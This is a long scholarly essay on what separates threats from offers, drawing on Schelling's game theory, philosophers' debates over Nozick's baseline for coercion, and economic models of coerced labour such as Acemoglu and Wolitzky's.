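If the deadline passes, a single act of punishment may achieve nothing. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to make him reveal where some money is hidden. The mate laughs because the captive couldn't tell them with his throat cut, and the captive knows it. Compellence therefore often means punishing someone until she acts, whereas a deterrent threat would punish her only if she acts. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity uses this method, as President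 Truman did in 1945 when he stopped supplying the French army until it left a valley in northern Italy.

Whoever applies pressure must also be able to bear it. Bob's demand for 40 is compellent because it requires Alice to act. If he Harms her every day until she pays, and he loses 2 each time, then after 20 days he will have lost as much as he is demanding.

Pressure works only if the target believes that giving in will end it. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only when it comes with an implicit promise to spare him if he complies. A country with a great capacity for surprise attack may find that promise hard to make, and its enemy may strike first out of fear. For the same reason, a government that wants spies to give themselves up has to promise them immunity as well as threaten relentless pursuit.

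Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, examined threats by a proposer who can't commit to punishing a refusal or to sparing someone who pays. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he can't extract any money. If he would benefit from carrying it out, his success depends on whether he could make the same threat again after being paid. The original Bob, who loses 2 by harming Alice, is in the first position. The Bob who enjoys harming her is in the second, so she has good reason to wonder whether he would threaten her again after she paid.

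Distinguishing deterrence from compellence does not separate threats from offers, because offers can do either. A shop ends its sale on Saturday because customers, too, could otherwise keep putting off a decision. The lecture notes *credible commitments* give the example of promising the Soviet Union economic aid for every year in which it did not attack Western Europe. This would have been deterrence by promise, though a poor kind, because it would have required continual payments that might have strengthened the enemy. Whether a threat deters or compels also depends on what was happening before it. If Alice has paid Bob every month for years, he can describe his threat as deterring her from stopping rather than compelling her to pay.

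### What threats and promises cost

Schelling noticed a difference that looks more useful, which is that someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to do so when it fails.

Bob's original proposals show the pattern. If Alice accepts his offer to Help for 20, he has to Help, which costs him 6. If she refuses, he Rests and loses nothing. If she pays the 40 he demands in his threat, he Rests, which he prefers anyway. If she refuses, he has to Harm her, which costs him 2. If she pays with probability *p*, Bob's expected cost is 6*p* for the offer and 2(1 − *p*) for the threat. When *p* is 0.9, these are 5.4 and 0.2.

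With the payments included, his expected gain is 14*p* from the offer and 42*p* − 2 from the threat. The threat is worth making if she gives in more than one time in 21.

The size of a threat matters less than the size of a promise. If Bob offers Alice twice as much help as she needs to be persuaded, he has to deliver all of it, but he can threaten twice as much harm as necessary and carry out none of it if she gives in. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made people doubt it or if there was some risk of having to carry it out.

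A definition based on this difference would still depend on a baseline. It would call a proposal a threat if the proposer is worse off when the target refuses and he 
carries it out, and an offer if he is worse off when she accepts and he carries it out. The Bob who enjoys doing harm is a problem for this definition, as he was for the timing of Bob's temptation to break his word, because his robbery counts as an offer. The kinder Bob, who enjoys helping, makes a threat if he asks to be paid for it. In both cases the definition gives the same answer as taking Alice's baseline to be whatever Bob would do if left to himself. It moves the baseline from her payoffs to his, because "worse off" for Bob means compared with what he would otherwise have chosen.

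Eaton and Engers (1994), in *Threats and Promises*, point out that either method of influence could lead to an efficient result if information were perfect. But when the parties are unsure of each other's costs and benefits, one may take an action just to mislead the other about how much he wants to take it. Attempts to discourage an action can therefore encourage it, as when a neighbor plays the drums more because he hopes to be paid to stop.

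### Leaving something to chance

A threat that might fail can be too dangerous to make. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certainty.

Suppose Bob's Harm is a fire that could spread to his own house, so that it would cost him 200 instead of 2. He asks Alice for only 10, but he thinks that one time in ten she will refuse whatever he does, perhaps because she never gets the message. If he commits himself to starting the fire whenever she refuses, his expected gain is

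0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

so the threat isn't worth making. Now suppose he commits himself to only a one-in-four chance of fire. By refusing, Alice would lose 12.5 on average, which is still more than the 10 he is asking for. His expected gain becomes

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 200 = 4.

Any chance above one in five would be enough to persuade her, and the closer he can get to that the better for him.

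But after a refusal, Bob would rather not run even a small risk of fire, so the decision has to be partly out of his hands. Schelling thought great powers did this, often without meaning to. When the Soviet Union created a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, and a false alarm or a mistake could have started a war that neither government had chosen. A limited war carried the same danger, so fighting one was a way to threaten a larger one. If a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of total war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the country still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

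Some threats begin to take effect as soon as someone makes them. Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun on him. The driver accelerates and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He has to risk a crash to make his point, and the risk continues until the hitchhiker complies.

### Cutting branches off a game tree

Schelling wrote mostly in words and small tables. Klein and O'Flaherty (1993), in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, gave a more formal version of some of his ideas, and van Rooij and Franke used the same approach in 2012 to study the language of threats. They start with a game tree, which shows each player's choices in order, and they treat a commitment as cutting off some of its branches. In Bob's case, Alice first decides whether to pay, and then he decides what to do. If the price is 20, the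 tree has six endings:

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Alice gets | Bob gets | Which proposal leaves this branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rest | −20 | 30 | Threat |
| Pay | Help | 10 | 24 | Offer |
| Pay | Harm | −70 | 28 | Neither |
| Refuse | Rest | 0 | 10 | Offer |
| Refuse | Help | 30 | 4 | Neither |
| Refuse | Harm | −50 | 8 | Threat |

The offer is "Pay 20 and I will Help, otherwise I Rest", and the threat is "Pay 20 and I will Rest, otherwise I Harm". Each proposal reduces the game tree to one outcome for each of Alice's moves.

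The tree shows something the payoff tables did not, which is the option Bob cuts off. When he makes his threat, he gives up the chance to Rest after a refusal, which both of them would have preferred to Harm, whereas his offer gives up the chance to take the money and Rest, which only he would have preferred to Helping. This explains why people can release one another from promises but seldom need to ask permission to drop a threat. As Schelling noted, once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. The difference again disappears if Bob enjoys Harm.

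Van Rooij and Franke set out three conditions that a rational proposal of either kind must meet:

- Credibility: the target has reason to believe the proposer.
- Benefit: what the proposer expects to gain from her compliance exceeds what he expects the reward or punishment to cost him.
- Efficacy: the reward or punishment matters more to the target than the cost of complying.

For the offer, the last two conditions mean that both players prefer the ending in which she complies and gets the reward to the one in which she refuses and doesn't. For the threat, both must prefer the ending in which she complies and escapes punishment to the one in which she refuses and suffers it. Both of Bob's proposals meet these conditions. The offer gives Alice 10 instead of 0 and Bob 24 instead of 10, while the threat gives her −20 instead of −50 and him 30 instead of 8. But this is the same condition twice,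 with "gets the reward" in one place and "escapes punishment" in the other. Bob can use it to judge whether a proposal is worth making, but it doesn't show whether the proposal is a threat.

### Every threat contains a promise

The conditions also show why an effective threat has to include a promise not to do harm, and why an effective promise has to include a penalty for refusing. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will Harm her with probability *q* if she refuses and with probability *r* if she pays 40. Paying makes sense only if

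50(*q* − *r*) > 40,

so the earlier threshold of four fifths now applies to the difference between the two probabilities. If she is certain that he will Harm her when she refuses, but also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he will do it after she pays, she should keep her money.

The offer's threshold of two thirds likewise applies to the difference between the chance that Bob will Help if she pays and the chance that he will Help without payment, so she has no need to pay him if he will probably Help anyway.

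In ordinary speech, people leave out half of the proposal and expect the listener to supply it. "If you don't give me your wallet, I will punish you" suggests that the speaker won't punish someone who hands it over. Van Rooij and Franke explain that a rational speaker wants to be effective, so he wants his listener to understand both halves.

### Threats nobody should believe

Bob can't make himself unable to Rest just by saying so. Van Rooij and Franke admit that it is unrealistically strong to treat an announcement as if it removed an option, as cutting a branch off the diagram does. They suggest that reputation can make a threat credible if the two people will meet again, and that it helps to look desperate or irresponsible. In their own analysis, though, they assume that the speaker expects his listener to believe him.

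Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, make the same complaint about Schelling and about Klein and O'Flaherty, who take the power to commit for granted. Their own explanation is anger. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and leaves him $3. If she grabs, he can accept or punish her, and punishment leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money would accept the $3. But Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that people want to hurt those who frustrate them, and that frustration is the gap between what someone expected and the best he can now get. If he expected her to share, his frustration is 13 − 3 = 10. His payoff from accepting is then

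3 − *θ* × 10 × 17,

where *θ* measures how strongly anger affects him, and he prefers to punish if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and accepts.

Making a threat can make it credible. If the second player threatens to punish the first for grabbing, and believes that she believes him, he expects her to share, so he will be angry if she grabs. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by letting some second players send messages. Threats changed what people expected, led to more costly punishment, and deterred grabbing.

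Other theorists have tried to exclude threats that nobody should believe. Selten's test requires players to choose their best action at every point in the game, and it applies equally to promises. The stricter test in *Credible equilibrium* (2022) also covers both, requiring any "threat (or promise)" to be credible.

Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, found Selten's test too demanding for cryptography. Suppose one player scrambles a secret number and the other wins by guessing it. The guesser's best action is always to guess right, but no feasible computer program can reliably do that, so nobody can pass the test. They observed that a player who fails to choose the best action isn't necessarily threatening anyone, since failing to break a code, for example, does the other player no harm.

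They therefore defined an empty threat directly. A player faces one if she would do better by departing from her planned move, assuming that everyone acts free of empty threats from then on. Because the definition refers to itself, it has to be applied from the last move backwards. In a threat-free Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and no player faces an empty threat at any point.

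The definition excludes the original Bob's robbery, as Selten's test does, because Alice would do better to refuse and let him Rest.

Now suppose Bob would be so furious at a refusal that harming Alice would bring him 12, though harming her after she paid would still cost him 2. Refusing can't help her, because he will Harm her and she will get −50. Her payment of 40 is therefore part of a threat-free equilibrium, even though he is robbing her. Gradwohl and colleagues set out to exclude only empty threats, which may be enough for cryptography. But as a formal test for coercion, their definition would miss robbers who are willing to carry out their threats.

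### Good or bad compared with what?

Van Rooij and Franke treat threats and promises as commitments meant to change what someone else does, and distinguish them by whether the consequences are bad or good for that person. Their formulas use *P* for punishment and *R* for reward, so they have sorted the consequences into bad and good before the analysis begins.

English speakers seem to sort threats and promises in the same way. "You will give me your wallet or I will punish you" is a natural threat. "You will not give me your wallet or I will reward you splendidly" ought to be a promise by the same logic, but it sounds strange, and if it means anything, it suggests the reward is a punishment. Van Rooij and Franke argue that a rational speaker wouldn't make a promise in this form because it would be a poor way to influence the listener. Their argument explains how people word a threat or a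 promise once they know which one they are making.

The game tree alone doesn't show whether Rest is a reward or a penalty for Alice. She gets 0 when Bob Rests, which he does if she complies with his threat or turns down his offer. That 0 is a reward if she compares it with Harm and a penalty if she compares it with Help.

Schiller defines a threat more specifically, as a move intended to make the other player accept that she is now in a different game, one in which her favorite action is likely to bring retaliation. In his example, Biggs can take the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 to him, or leave it for Wedge. Wedge says she will punch him if he takes it, which would reduce his payoff to −10. If he believes her, they are now playing a different game. A third person, Luke, could also tell Biggs that Wedge will punch him, but this would only be a warning, because Luke has no power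 to change the game.

This account compares the new game with the one the players had accepted before. It classifies both of Bob's proposals correctly, because his threat adds a penalty to the game and his offer adds a reward. But what people have accepted can already include a threat. Schiller says that if there were a convention of punching whoever takes the last slice, and Biggs ought to know about it, then mentioning it would not be a threat. By the same reasoning, if everyone in the neighborhood already knows what happens to people who don't pay for protection, a gangster who reminds a shopkeeper of it is only giving a warning.

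Schelling mentioned in passing that people in ordinary haggling may take the status quo as their zero point and look for gains to both sides, while a strike, a price war or extortion may involve threats of damage. This baseline gives the right answer for Bob as long as he has been Resting. But Schelling's own account of compellence shows how easily a proposer can change the status quo. Suppose Bob starts to Harm Alice every day and says that he will stop on any day when she pays him 40. By the second week, the status quo is −50. If she refuses, she stays there, and if she pays, she rises to −40. Measured from the status quo, he is now making her an offer. It counts as a threat only if we measure from how things stood before he started, or say that he should never have started.

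## Nozick's baseline and the replies to it, from 1969

Bob's plan to Harm Alice every day until she pays is close to an example in the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". To state exactly when one person coerces another, Nozick had to define a threat. He compared what will happen to the target if she refuses with what would happen to her in the normal or expected course of events. Many later philosophers kept this comparison and argued about what "expected" means.

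### The test as an inequality

Let *b* be Alice's payoff if she refuses Bob's proposal, and let *n* be what she would get by acting the same way in the normal course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than normal, so

*b* < *n*.

For an offer, *b* = *n*. If Bob normally Rests, *n* is 0. His robbery is then a threat, because *b* is −50, and his sale is an offer, because *b* is 0.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline *n*, because the same words can express either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. Someone who refuses to pay dies in both cases, but the robber's victim would normally have lived, while the company's customer would normally have died of the disease.

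The test compares the baseline with Alice's payoff from refusing, even when accepting would leave her with less. Accepting is worse for her when Bob asks too much for Help, as in the earlier case of 35, and a test based on the lower payoff would misclassify his bad offer as a threat. The encyclopedia's method, which avoids this mistake, is to take the proposer's action in each case and pick the one the target likes less. Alice likes Rest less than Help, and Bob Rests if she refuses, so her payoff from refusing is the one to compare with the baseline.

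According to a 2026 course handout on Nozick's essay, he counted a threat as coercion only if the target complies, she does so partly to avoid the threatened consequence, and the proposer chose that consequence partly because it makes refusing worse for her. The last condition separates threats from warnings, but it is sometimes hard to say which one a statement is. For example, an employer might intend to close anyway if his workers vote for a union, yet tell them so in the hope of changing the vote.

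Nozick also discussed a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. This makes talking worse than usual, so *b* < *n*. But if you talk anyway, you are no worse off than if you had kept quiet, and Nozick did not think the man had coerced you into silence.

### When "expected" has two meanings

The normal course of events can mean what we would predict or what morality requires. These usually agree. For example, we predict that people won't shoot one another, and morality requires them not to. In Nozick's best-known cases, the two can differ.

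In the first, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. Suppose the beating is worth −50 to the slave and the task −20. Judging by the past, the slave will get −50 if nothing changes, so refusing makes him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. But the owner ought not to beat him at all, or to own him. If the baseline is what ought to happen, *n* is at least 0, so refusing makes the slave worse off and the proposal is a threat.

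The drug supplier's case gives the opposite result. He has been selling an addict a daily dose for $20, but now he will sell it only if the addict also performs an unpleasant task, such as beating someone up. Suppose the dose is worth $50 to the addict and the task is as bad for him as losing $15. He expected to gain $30, but now he will gain $15 if he agrees and nothing if he refuses, so the proposal is a threat on the predicted baseline. If morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs, the moral baseline is $0 and the proposal is an offer. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer on either baseline, because the addict expected nothing from him.

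A passer-by's proposal to save a drowning man for a fee is harder to classify as a threat or an offer, because each baseline can take either value. Suppose drowning is worth −1,000 to the man and the fee is 100.

| Case | Complies | Refuses | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner | −20 | −50 | −50: offer | 0: threat |
| Drug supplier | 15 | 0 | 30: threat | 0: offer |
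| Passer-by, where people usually rescue strangers | −100 | −1,000 | 0: threat | 0 if he has a duty to help: threat; −1,000 if not: offer |
| Passer-by, where people usually don't | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000: offer | the same as in the row above |

A strict inequality gives an odd result if people sometimes help. If there is one chance in a hundred that the passer-by would have saved the man for nothing, the predicted baseline is −990, and since −1,000 is lower, the passer-by is making a threat. Requiring *b* to be well below *n* avoids this. According to Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), Nozick did require the consequences to be considerably worse than expected. That deals with the one chance in a hundred but leaves open how large the gap must be.

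### Letting the target choose the baseline

When the two baselines disagree, Nozick used whichever course of events the target would prefer. This amounts to setting

*n* = the larger of the predicted baseline and the moral baseline.

The slave prefers the moral baseline, which is 0, and the addict prefers the predicted one, which is 30. Both proposals therefore count as threats. A proposal is an offer only if someone who refuses it ends up at least as well off as under both baselines.

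The rule gives a sensible answer about the Bob who enjoys doing harm, because it uses the moral baseline of 0 and so counts his demand as a threat. It is less clearly right about the kinder Bob, who would have Helped for nothing and now wants 14. Here it uses the predicted baseline of 30, and Alice gets 0 if she refuses, so his demand counts as a threat even if he never owed her any help. Zimmerman cites an example from Daniel Lyons that supports this verdict. A donor who has given money to a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He doesn't owe the college anything, and his cause may be just, but it seems natural to call this a threat.

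But an ordinary price rise has the same structure, and few people would call it a threat. When Bob raises his usual price from 18 to 29, refusing leaves Alice below the 12 she expected. Zimmerman reports that Harry Frankfurt made this objection, and the handout makes a similar one about a shop that raises the price of bread. Zimmerman answers by asking what the buyer could do for herself. If Carol also sells help for 18, Alice can turn Bob down and still gain 12, so *b* = *n* and his new price is just unattractive. This answer fails when Bob is the only seller, because refusing then does leave Alice with less than she expected, and the test still classifies his price rise as a threat.

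Nozick's other criterion was whether the target would choose to move from the situation before the proposal to the situation after it. Before Bob speaks, Alice has 0. His offer gives her a choice between 10 and 0, so she would be glad to move. His threat gives her a choice between −40 and −50, so she would rather stay at 0. If *a* is her payoff from complying, this criterion compares *n* with the larger of *a* and *b*, whereas the earlier test compares *n* with *b* alone.

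For both of Bob's original proposals the two methods agree. They disagree when *a* is above the baseline and *b* is below it.

### Throffers

Steiner's *Individual Liberty* (1975) introduced the word "throffer" for these mixed proposals, such as Bob's "Pay 20 and I will Help, otherwise I Harm". Refusing leaves Alice worse off than normal, so the proposal is a threat by Nozick's inequality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as one. But Alice would choose to move from 0 to a situation where she can have 10, so it is an offer by the other criterion.

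If Bob asks *p*, paying leaves her with 30 − *p*. If *p* is below 30, she is better off than if he had said nothing. If *p* is between 30 and 80, she will still pay, because refusing would leave her with −50, but she would rather he had said nothing. By Steiner's inequalities, the proposal is then no longer a throffer but a plain threat.

The threatening half of a throffer is therefore unnecessary if Bob knows what Help is worth to Alice, since she would accept the offer alone at any price below 30. The threat matters when he isn't sure. If Help is worth only 10 to her and the price is 20, she would turn down the offer alone and stay at 0, but with Harm as the alternative she pays and ends up at −10. The same proposal is a throffer if she values Help at 30 and a threat if she values it at 10, so Bob can make it without knowing which it is.

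Welfare programs that offer people work and cut the benefits of those who refuse are a familiar example. Suppose that a woman receives 100 a week, the job would be worth 130 to her after allowing for the effort, and refusing it would reduce her benefits to 60. If the baseline *n* is what she receives now, the program is a throffer, because 130 > 100 > 60. Someone who thinks that the state owes her nothing could set *n* at 0. Both options would then be above the baseline, and the program would be an offer combined with a gift, since she would get 60 even if she refused the job.

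### Baselines from wishes and from rights

Michael Gorr wanted the target's preferences to determine the baseline in every case. Nozick let them decide only when the two baselines differ, and Gorr argued that it is unclear why they should matter less when the two coincide.

If the baseline is whatever the recipient would like, almost every sale becomes a threat. Alice would like Bob to Help her for free, which would give her 30. Against that baseline, his honest offer has 0 < 30 and counts as a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with workers who would like to be paid for doing nothing and customers who would like free electricity. Gorr accepted some surprising results. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. Gorr would count this proposal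 as coercive.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) used the moral baseline instead. For Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights. So *n* is what she is entitled to. Kiener gives two examples. In the first, an employer tells a worker that he will fire her unless she sleeps with him. In the second, he tells her that he will fire her unless she does her job. She loses the same job if she refuses, so *b* is the same in both cases. But she is entitled to keep her job if she refuses sex and not if she refuses to work, so only the first proposal is a threat.

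Wertheimer thought that a threat coerces only if the target has no reasonable choice except to give in, which is another moral judgment. A threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but it might not justify committing a murder.

For this part of the problem, Zimmerman proposed that *a* − *b* must reach some threshold, whose exact level is uncertain. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" isn't coercive, because nobody would mind tied shoelaces that much. Zimmerman was unsure whether it is coercive to demand $199 by threatening to throw ink on a $200 blazer. The blazer example points to a weakness in the formula, which implies that a robber coerces his victim less the more he takes from her. If Bob threatens Harm and asks for 10, Alice gains 40 by paying, but if he asks for 49, she gains only 1.

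A baseline of rights has another problem. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting within the law. If the gunman has no right not to be shot in that situation, *b* isn't below *n*, and on this baseline the officer hasn't threatened him. Most people would say that the officer has threatened him and is justified in doing so.

Blackmail raises a different problem. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report a criminal to the police unless the criminal enrolls in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate and leaves the criminal no worse off than he is entitled to be, so *b* = *n*. Some philosophers who favor a moral baseline therefore add a condition about improper links between the demand and the threatened act. This may well be right about blackmail, but it no longer explains the wrong by the size of *b*.

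### What the proposer has prevented

Zimmerman objected to moral baselines because he wanted to know whether a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation is coerced. Nozick had argued in 1974 that such a worker chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. On that view, we must decide whether the labor market is just before we can tell whether it is coercive, and Zimmerman thought the answer would no longer matter by then. People object to coercion because it takes away freedom, and he wanted a definition that explained how it does so.

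Zimmerman therefore kept the predicted baseline and conceded that the slave owner is making an offer, but he thought an offer could be coercive. His account adds a number, *m*, for what the target would have if the proposer were not actively preventing it. An offer is coercive if *m* is far better for her than the situation she is in and was a real possibility. The slave owner prevents the slave from going free, so his offer is coercive. The owner would lose a lot by freeing him, but Zimmerman did not think this made freedom any less feasible. A proposer's losses affect feasibility only when all he has done is fail to help.

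Zimmerman's main example, which he credits to Stephen Stich, involves two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland and leaves him on the beach. The next day he offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. In another version, the owner of the only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets there before him and makes the same offer. Let starving be worth −100, the island job 5 and a job on the mainland 50:

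| Who makes the offer | Accepts | Refuses | Predicted baseline | Without the proposer's interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapper | 5 | −100 | −100 | 50 |
| Other owner | 5 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The castaway has the same choice in both cases. For Zimmerman, both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him. The passer-by who wants a fee for a rescue is like the other owner, unless he had earlier taken the life jacket out of the boat. A man who buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, while one who charges the same price because an accident destroyed everyone else's supply only exploits them. (Economists have since modeled employers who deliberately worsen a worker's alternatives before making an offer.)

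This account doesn't appeal to rights, but Zimmerman reports a pair of cases that challenges it. In the first, someone steals a car that a man needs to earn a living, and offers to return it if he does an unpleasant task. In the second, the man had stolen the car himself years before, and its owner takes it back and makes the same offer. The payoffs can be identical, and in both cases the proposer has removed the man from the situation he prefers. The only important difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether the owner's offer is coercive, and suggested that we might have to give up some of our intuitions. But if we think that the thief coerces the man and the owner doesn't, we are using a moral baseline.

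Zimmerman also found that his account had to consider intentions. One prosecutor has a strong case, charges a suspect with trafficking in heroin, and only later thinks of offering a lesser charge in return for information. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thought only the second prosecutor was coercive, though both had put the suspect in the same position.

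The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument over coercive offers may be mostly about words. The kidnapping is what coerces the castaway, and we can say so whether or not we also call the job offer coercive.

### Four rules applied to Bob

Suppose Alice has a right to be left alone but no right to Bob's help. The table shows how the rules classify Bob's proposals. Where a rule depends only on *n*, the table includes the value of *n*.

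| Bob's proposal | Alice refuses | Predicted | Wertheimer | Nozick | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob: pay 20 for Help, otherwise Rest | 0 | 0: offer | 0: offer | 0: offer | Offer |
| Original Bob: pay 40 for Rest, otherwise Harm | −50 | 0: threat | 0: threat | 0: threat | Threat |
| Bob who enjoys harming: the same demand | −50 | −50: offer | 0: threat | 0: threat | Coercive offer |
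| Bob who enjoys helping: pay 14 for Help, otherwise Rest | 0 | 30: threat | 0: offer | 30: threat | Threat |

All four rules are right about the original Bob, but they disagree about the other two robbers. Alice's payoffs can't resolve this disagreement, because they are the same whichever robber she meets.

If Bob does whatever he likes best, we can work out the predicted baseline from his payoffs alone, but we can't tell from them whether to use it. The other rules need facts missing from a payoff table, such as what Alice has a right to or whether Bob is the reason she is stuck on the island. By the late 1980s, then, philosophers could write the difference between a threat and an offer as an exact comparison of two numbers, but one of the numbers had to come from outside the game. Later theorists tried to get that number from strategy instead, by asking what Bob would do to someone he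 knew would never respond to pressure.

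## Harm and reward as incentives in models, experiments and history, 1960 to 2026

Economists who study forced labor define coercion as an employer lowering what a worker would get if she refused to work for him. Like the philosophers' rules, this definition needs a baseline, because "lowering" implies a comparison. But economists have mostly asked when harming people is more profitable than rewarding them.

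### Pay and pain

An employer has to satisfy two constraints to get a worker to work hard. Under the participation constraint, the worker must be at least as well off accepting the job as refusing it. Under the incentive constraint, a worker who has accepted must be at least as well off working hard as slacking.

Alice's only choice is whether to pay, so Bob has to satisfy only the participation constraint. He can do this with an offer that makes acceptance better for her or a threat that makes refusal worse.

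Employment brings in the incentive constraint too. Suppose a worker succeeds nine times in ten if she works hard and five times in ten if she doesn't, and hard work costs her 6. Her employer sees only whether she succeeds. If she gets *s* after a success and *f* after a failure, she works hard when

0.9*s* + 0.1*f* − 6 ≥ 0.5*s* + 0.5*f*,

which means that *s* must exceed *f* by at least 15. She takes the job when

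0.9*s* + 0.1*f* − 6 ≥ *v*,

where *v* is the value of her best alternative.

She has no savings, so her employer can't fine her for failing. If he uses only wages, he has to pay her 15 for each success, which makes the job worth 7.5 to her on average. When *v* is 0, that is far more than he needs to pay to keep her. He could instead pay her 7.5 for a success and inflict pain worth −7.5 to her for a failure. The difference to her between success and failure is still 15, but the job is now worth 0 to her, and his average wage bill falls from 13.5 to 6.75. If *v* were 7.5 or more, inflicting pain would only cost him money, because he would have to raise her wages to make up for it.

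*Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe 1990) argues that threatening pain can be rational, and that employers inflict it on people who are poor in the sense of having bad alternatives. Chwe used the model to explain why employers beat child laborers but not adult ones during the industrial revolution.

The worker in Chwe's model faces a threat once she has the job, since her employer will hurt her if she fails. The job itself is closer to a bad offer. Her employer can't change *v*, what she gets by refusing, so she can turn him down and be no worse off than if they had never met. Chwe recognized that forcing someone to work means changing *v*, but left this out of the model.

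### Making refusal worse

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can harm workers for refusing his offer. He buys a quantity *g* of "guns", which stands for anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or a friendly court. A worker who refuses loses *g* before she gets away, so her payoff is *v* − *g*, where *v* is what she would get by refusing if there were no guns.

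Continuing the example with *v* at 0, suppose that the employer buys guns worth 5:

| Employer's methods | Worker gets after success | Worker gets after failure | Her average payoff, less effort | Average wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Wages and pain | 7.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Wages, pain and guns | 2.5 | −12.5 | −5 | 2.25 |

The guns lower the worker's payoff by 5 and save her employer 4.5 in wages. The remaining 0.5 of her loss is extra pain after failures, which benefits nobody, and the employer also has to pay for the guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that this kind of coercion always lowers the sum of the two parties' payoffs.

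In their general version, the worker chooses a probability of success *a*, at a cost *c*(*a*) that rises ever more steeply. A success is worth *R* to the employer, and guns cost him *ηχ*(*g*), where *η* is high if the law makes coercion difficult. His profit is

*a*(*R* − *w*) − *ηχ*(*g*), where *w* = (1 − *a*)*c′*(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *v* − *g*

is the wage for a success. One more unit of guns lets him cut this wage by one unit, and he pays it with probability *a*. He therefore buys guns until

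*χ′*(*g*) = *a*/*η*.

An employer who wants more effort will use more coercion, because a worker who succeeds more often has to be paid more often, and coercion reduces each payment.

Several results follow from this equation. A worker with worse alternatives accepts harsher terms and works harder, so her employer also finds it worthwhile to coerce her more. She is better off with an unproductive employer, because a productive one gains more from her effort. She has good reason to learn skills she could use elsewhere but little reason to learn skills useful only in her present job, and she may even gain by sabotaging her employer's equipment. If guns are cheap enough, her employer will make her work past the point where her extra output outweighs the added hardship to her.

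You can't tell from wages alone how much an employer coerces his workers. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found in 1974 that slaves in the American South were productive and received incomes close to those of comparable free workers, and argued that slavery may have been efficient. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a heavily coerced worker can also earn a high wage, because she works hard and succeeds often. You can see that her welfare is low from what would happen to her if she tried to leave.

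The same model addresses an old dispute about whether labor scarcity strengthens or weakens serfdom. When workers are scarce, their output sells for more, which makes coercion more profitable, but their alternatives also improve, which makes coercion less profitable. Scarcity increases coercion if the price effect is larger. After the Black Death, workers in Western Europe could run away to cities, and serfdom declined. In Eastern Europe, where cities were fewer and weaker, landowners were selling grain to the West, and forced labor increased as the population fell. The explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky fitted it to events historians already knew about, so those events are only a weak test of it.

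Blattman (2010), in *the economics of child soldiering*, describes a theory of rebel armies that he developed with Bernd Beber. In the theory, able people have good alternatives and will run away if coerced, so a commander has to reward them. He can trick or threaten only people of low ability into fighting, which helps explain why some groups recruit children.

In all these cases, economists measure coercion from *v*, what the worker would get if her employer left her alone. But *v* can depend on what other employers do. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who escapes meets another coercive employer with probability *γ*, and otherwise reaches a free job worth *F*. If employers use guns worth *G* on average,

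*v* = *F* − *Gγ*/(1 − *γ*).

With *F* at 50, *G* at 20 and an even chance of recapture, *v* is 30. Someone who owned no guns could hire her for little more than 30, although she would be worth 50 in a free market. By the economists' definition, he doesn't coerce her. He is like the second factory owner on Zimmerman's island, who profited from a kidnapping he had no part in.

### One punishment, many targets

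When someone obeys a threat, the proposer still has the punishment and can threaten the next person with it, but uses up a reward each time someone earns it. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Gerrit De Geest called this the multiplication effect in 2010. For example, a gun is expensive, but an employer can use the same one to threaten many workers.

Suppose that Bob can carry out Harm only once, and that he has ten neighbors in Alice's position. He lists their names and announces that he will Harm the first person on the list who refuses to pay him 40. The first neighbor pays, because refusing would cost her 50. The second expects the first to pay, so she faces the same choice and pays too, and so on down the list. Bob collects 400 and harms nobody. If he sold Help to all ten, he would have to spend 60 providing it. He could also offer all ten a single reward, promising Help to whoever did the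 most for him. But Help is worth only 30 to the winner, so the ten together would have no reason to give up more than 30 for it.

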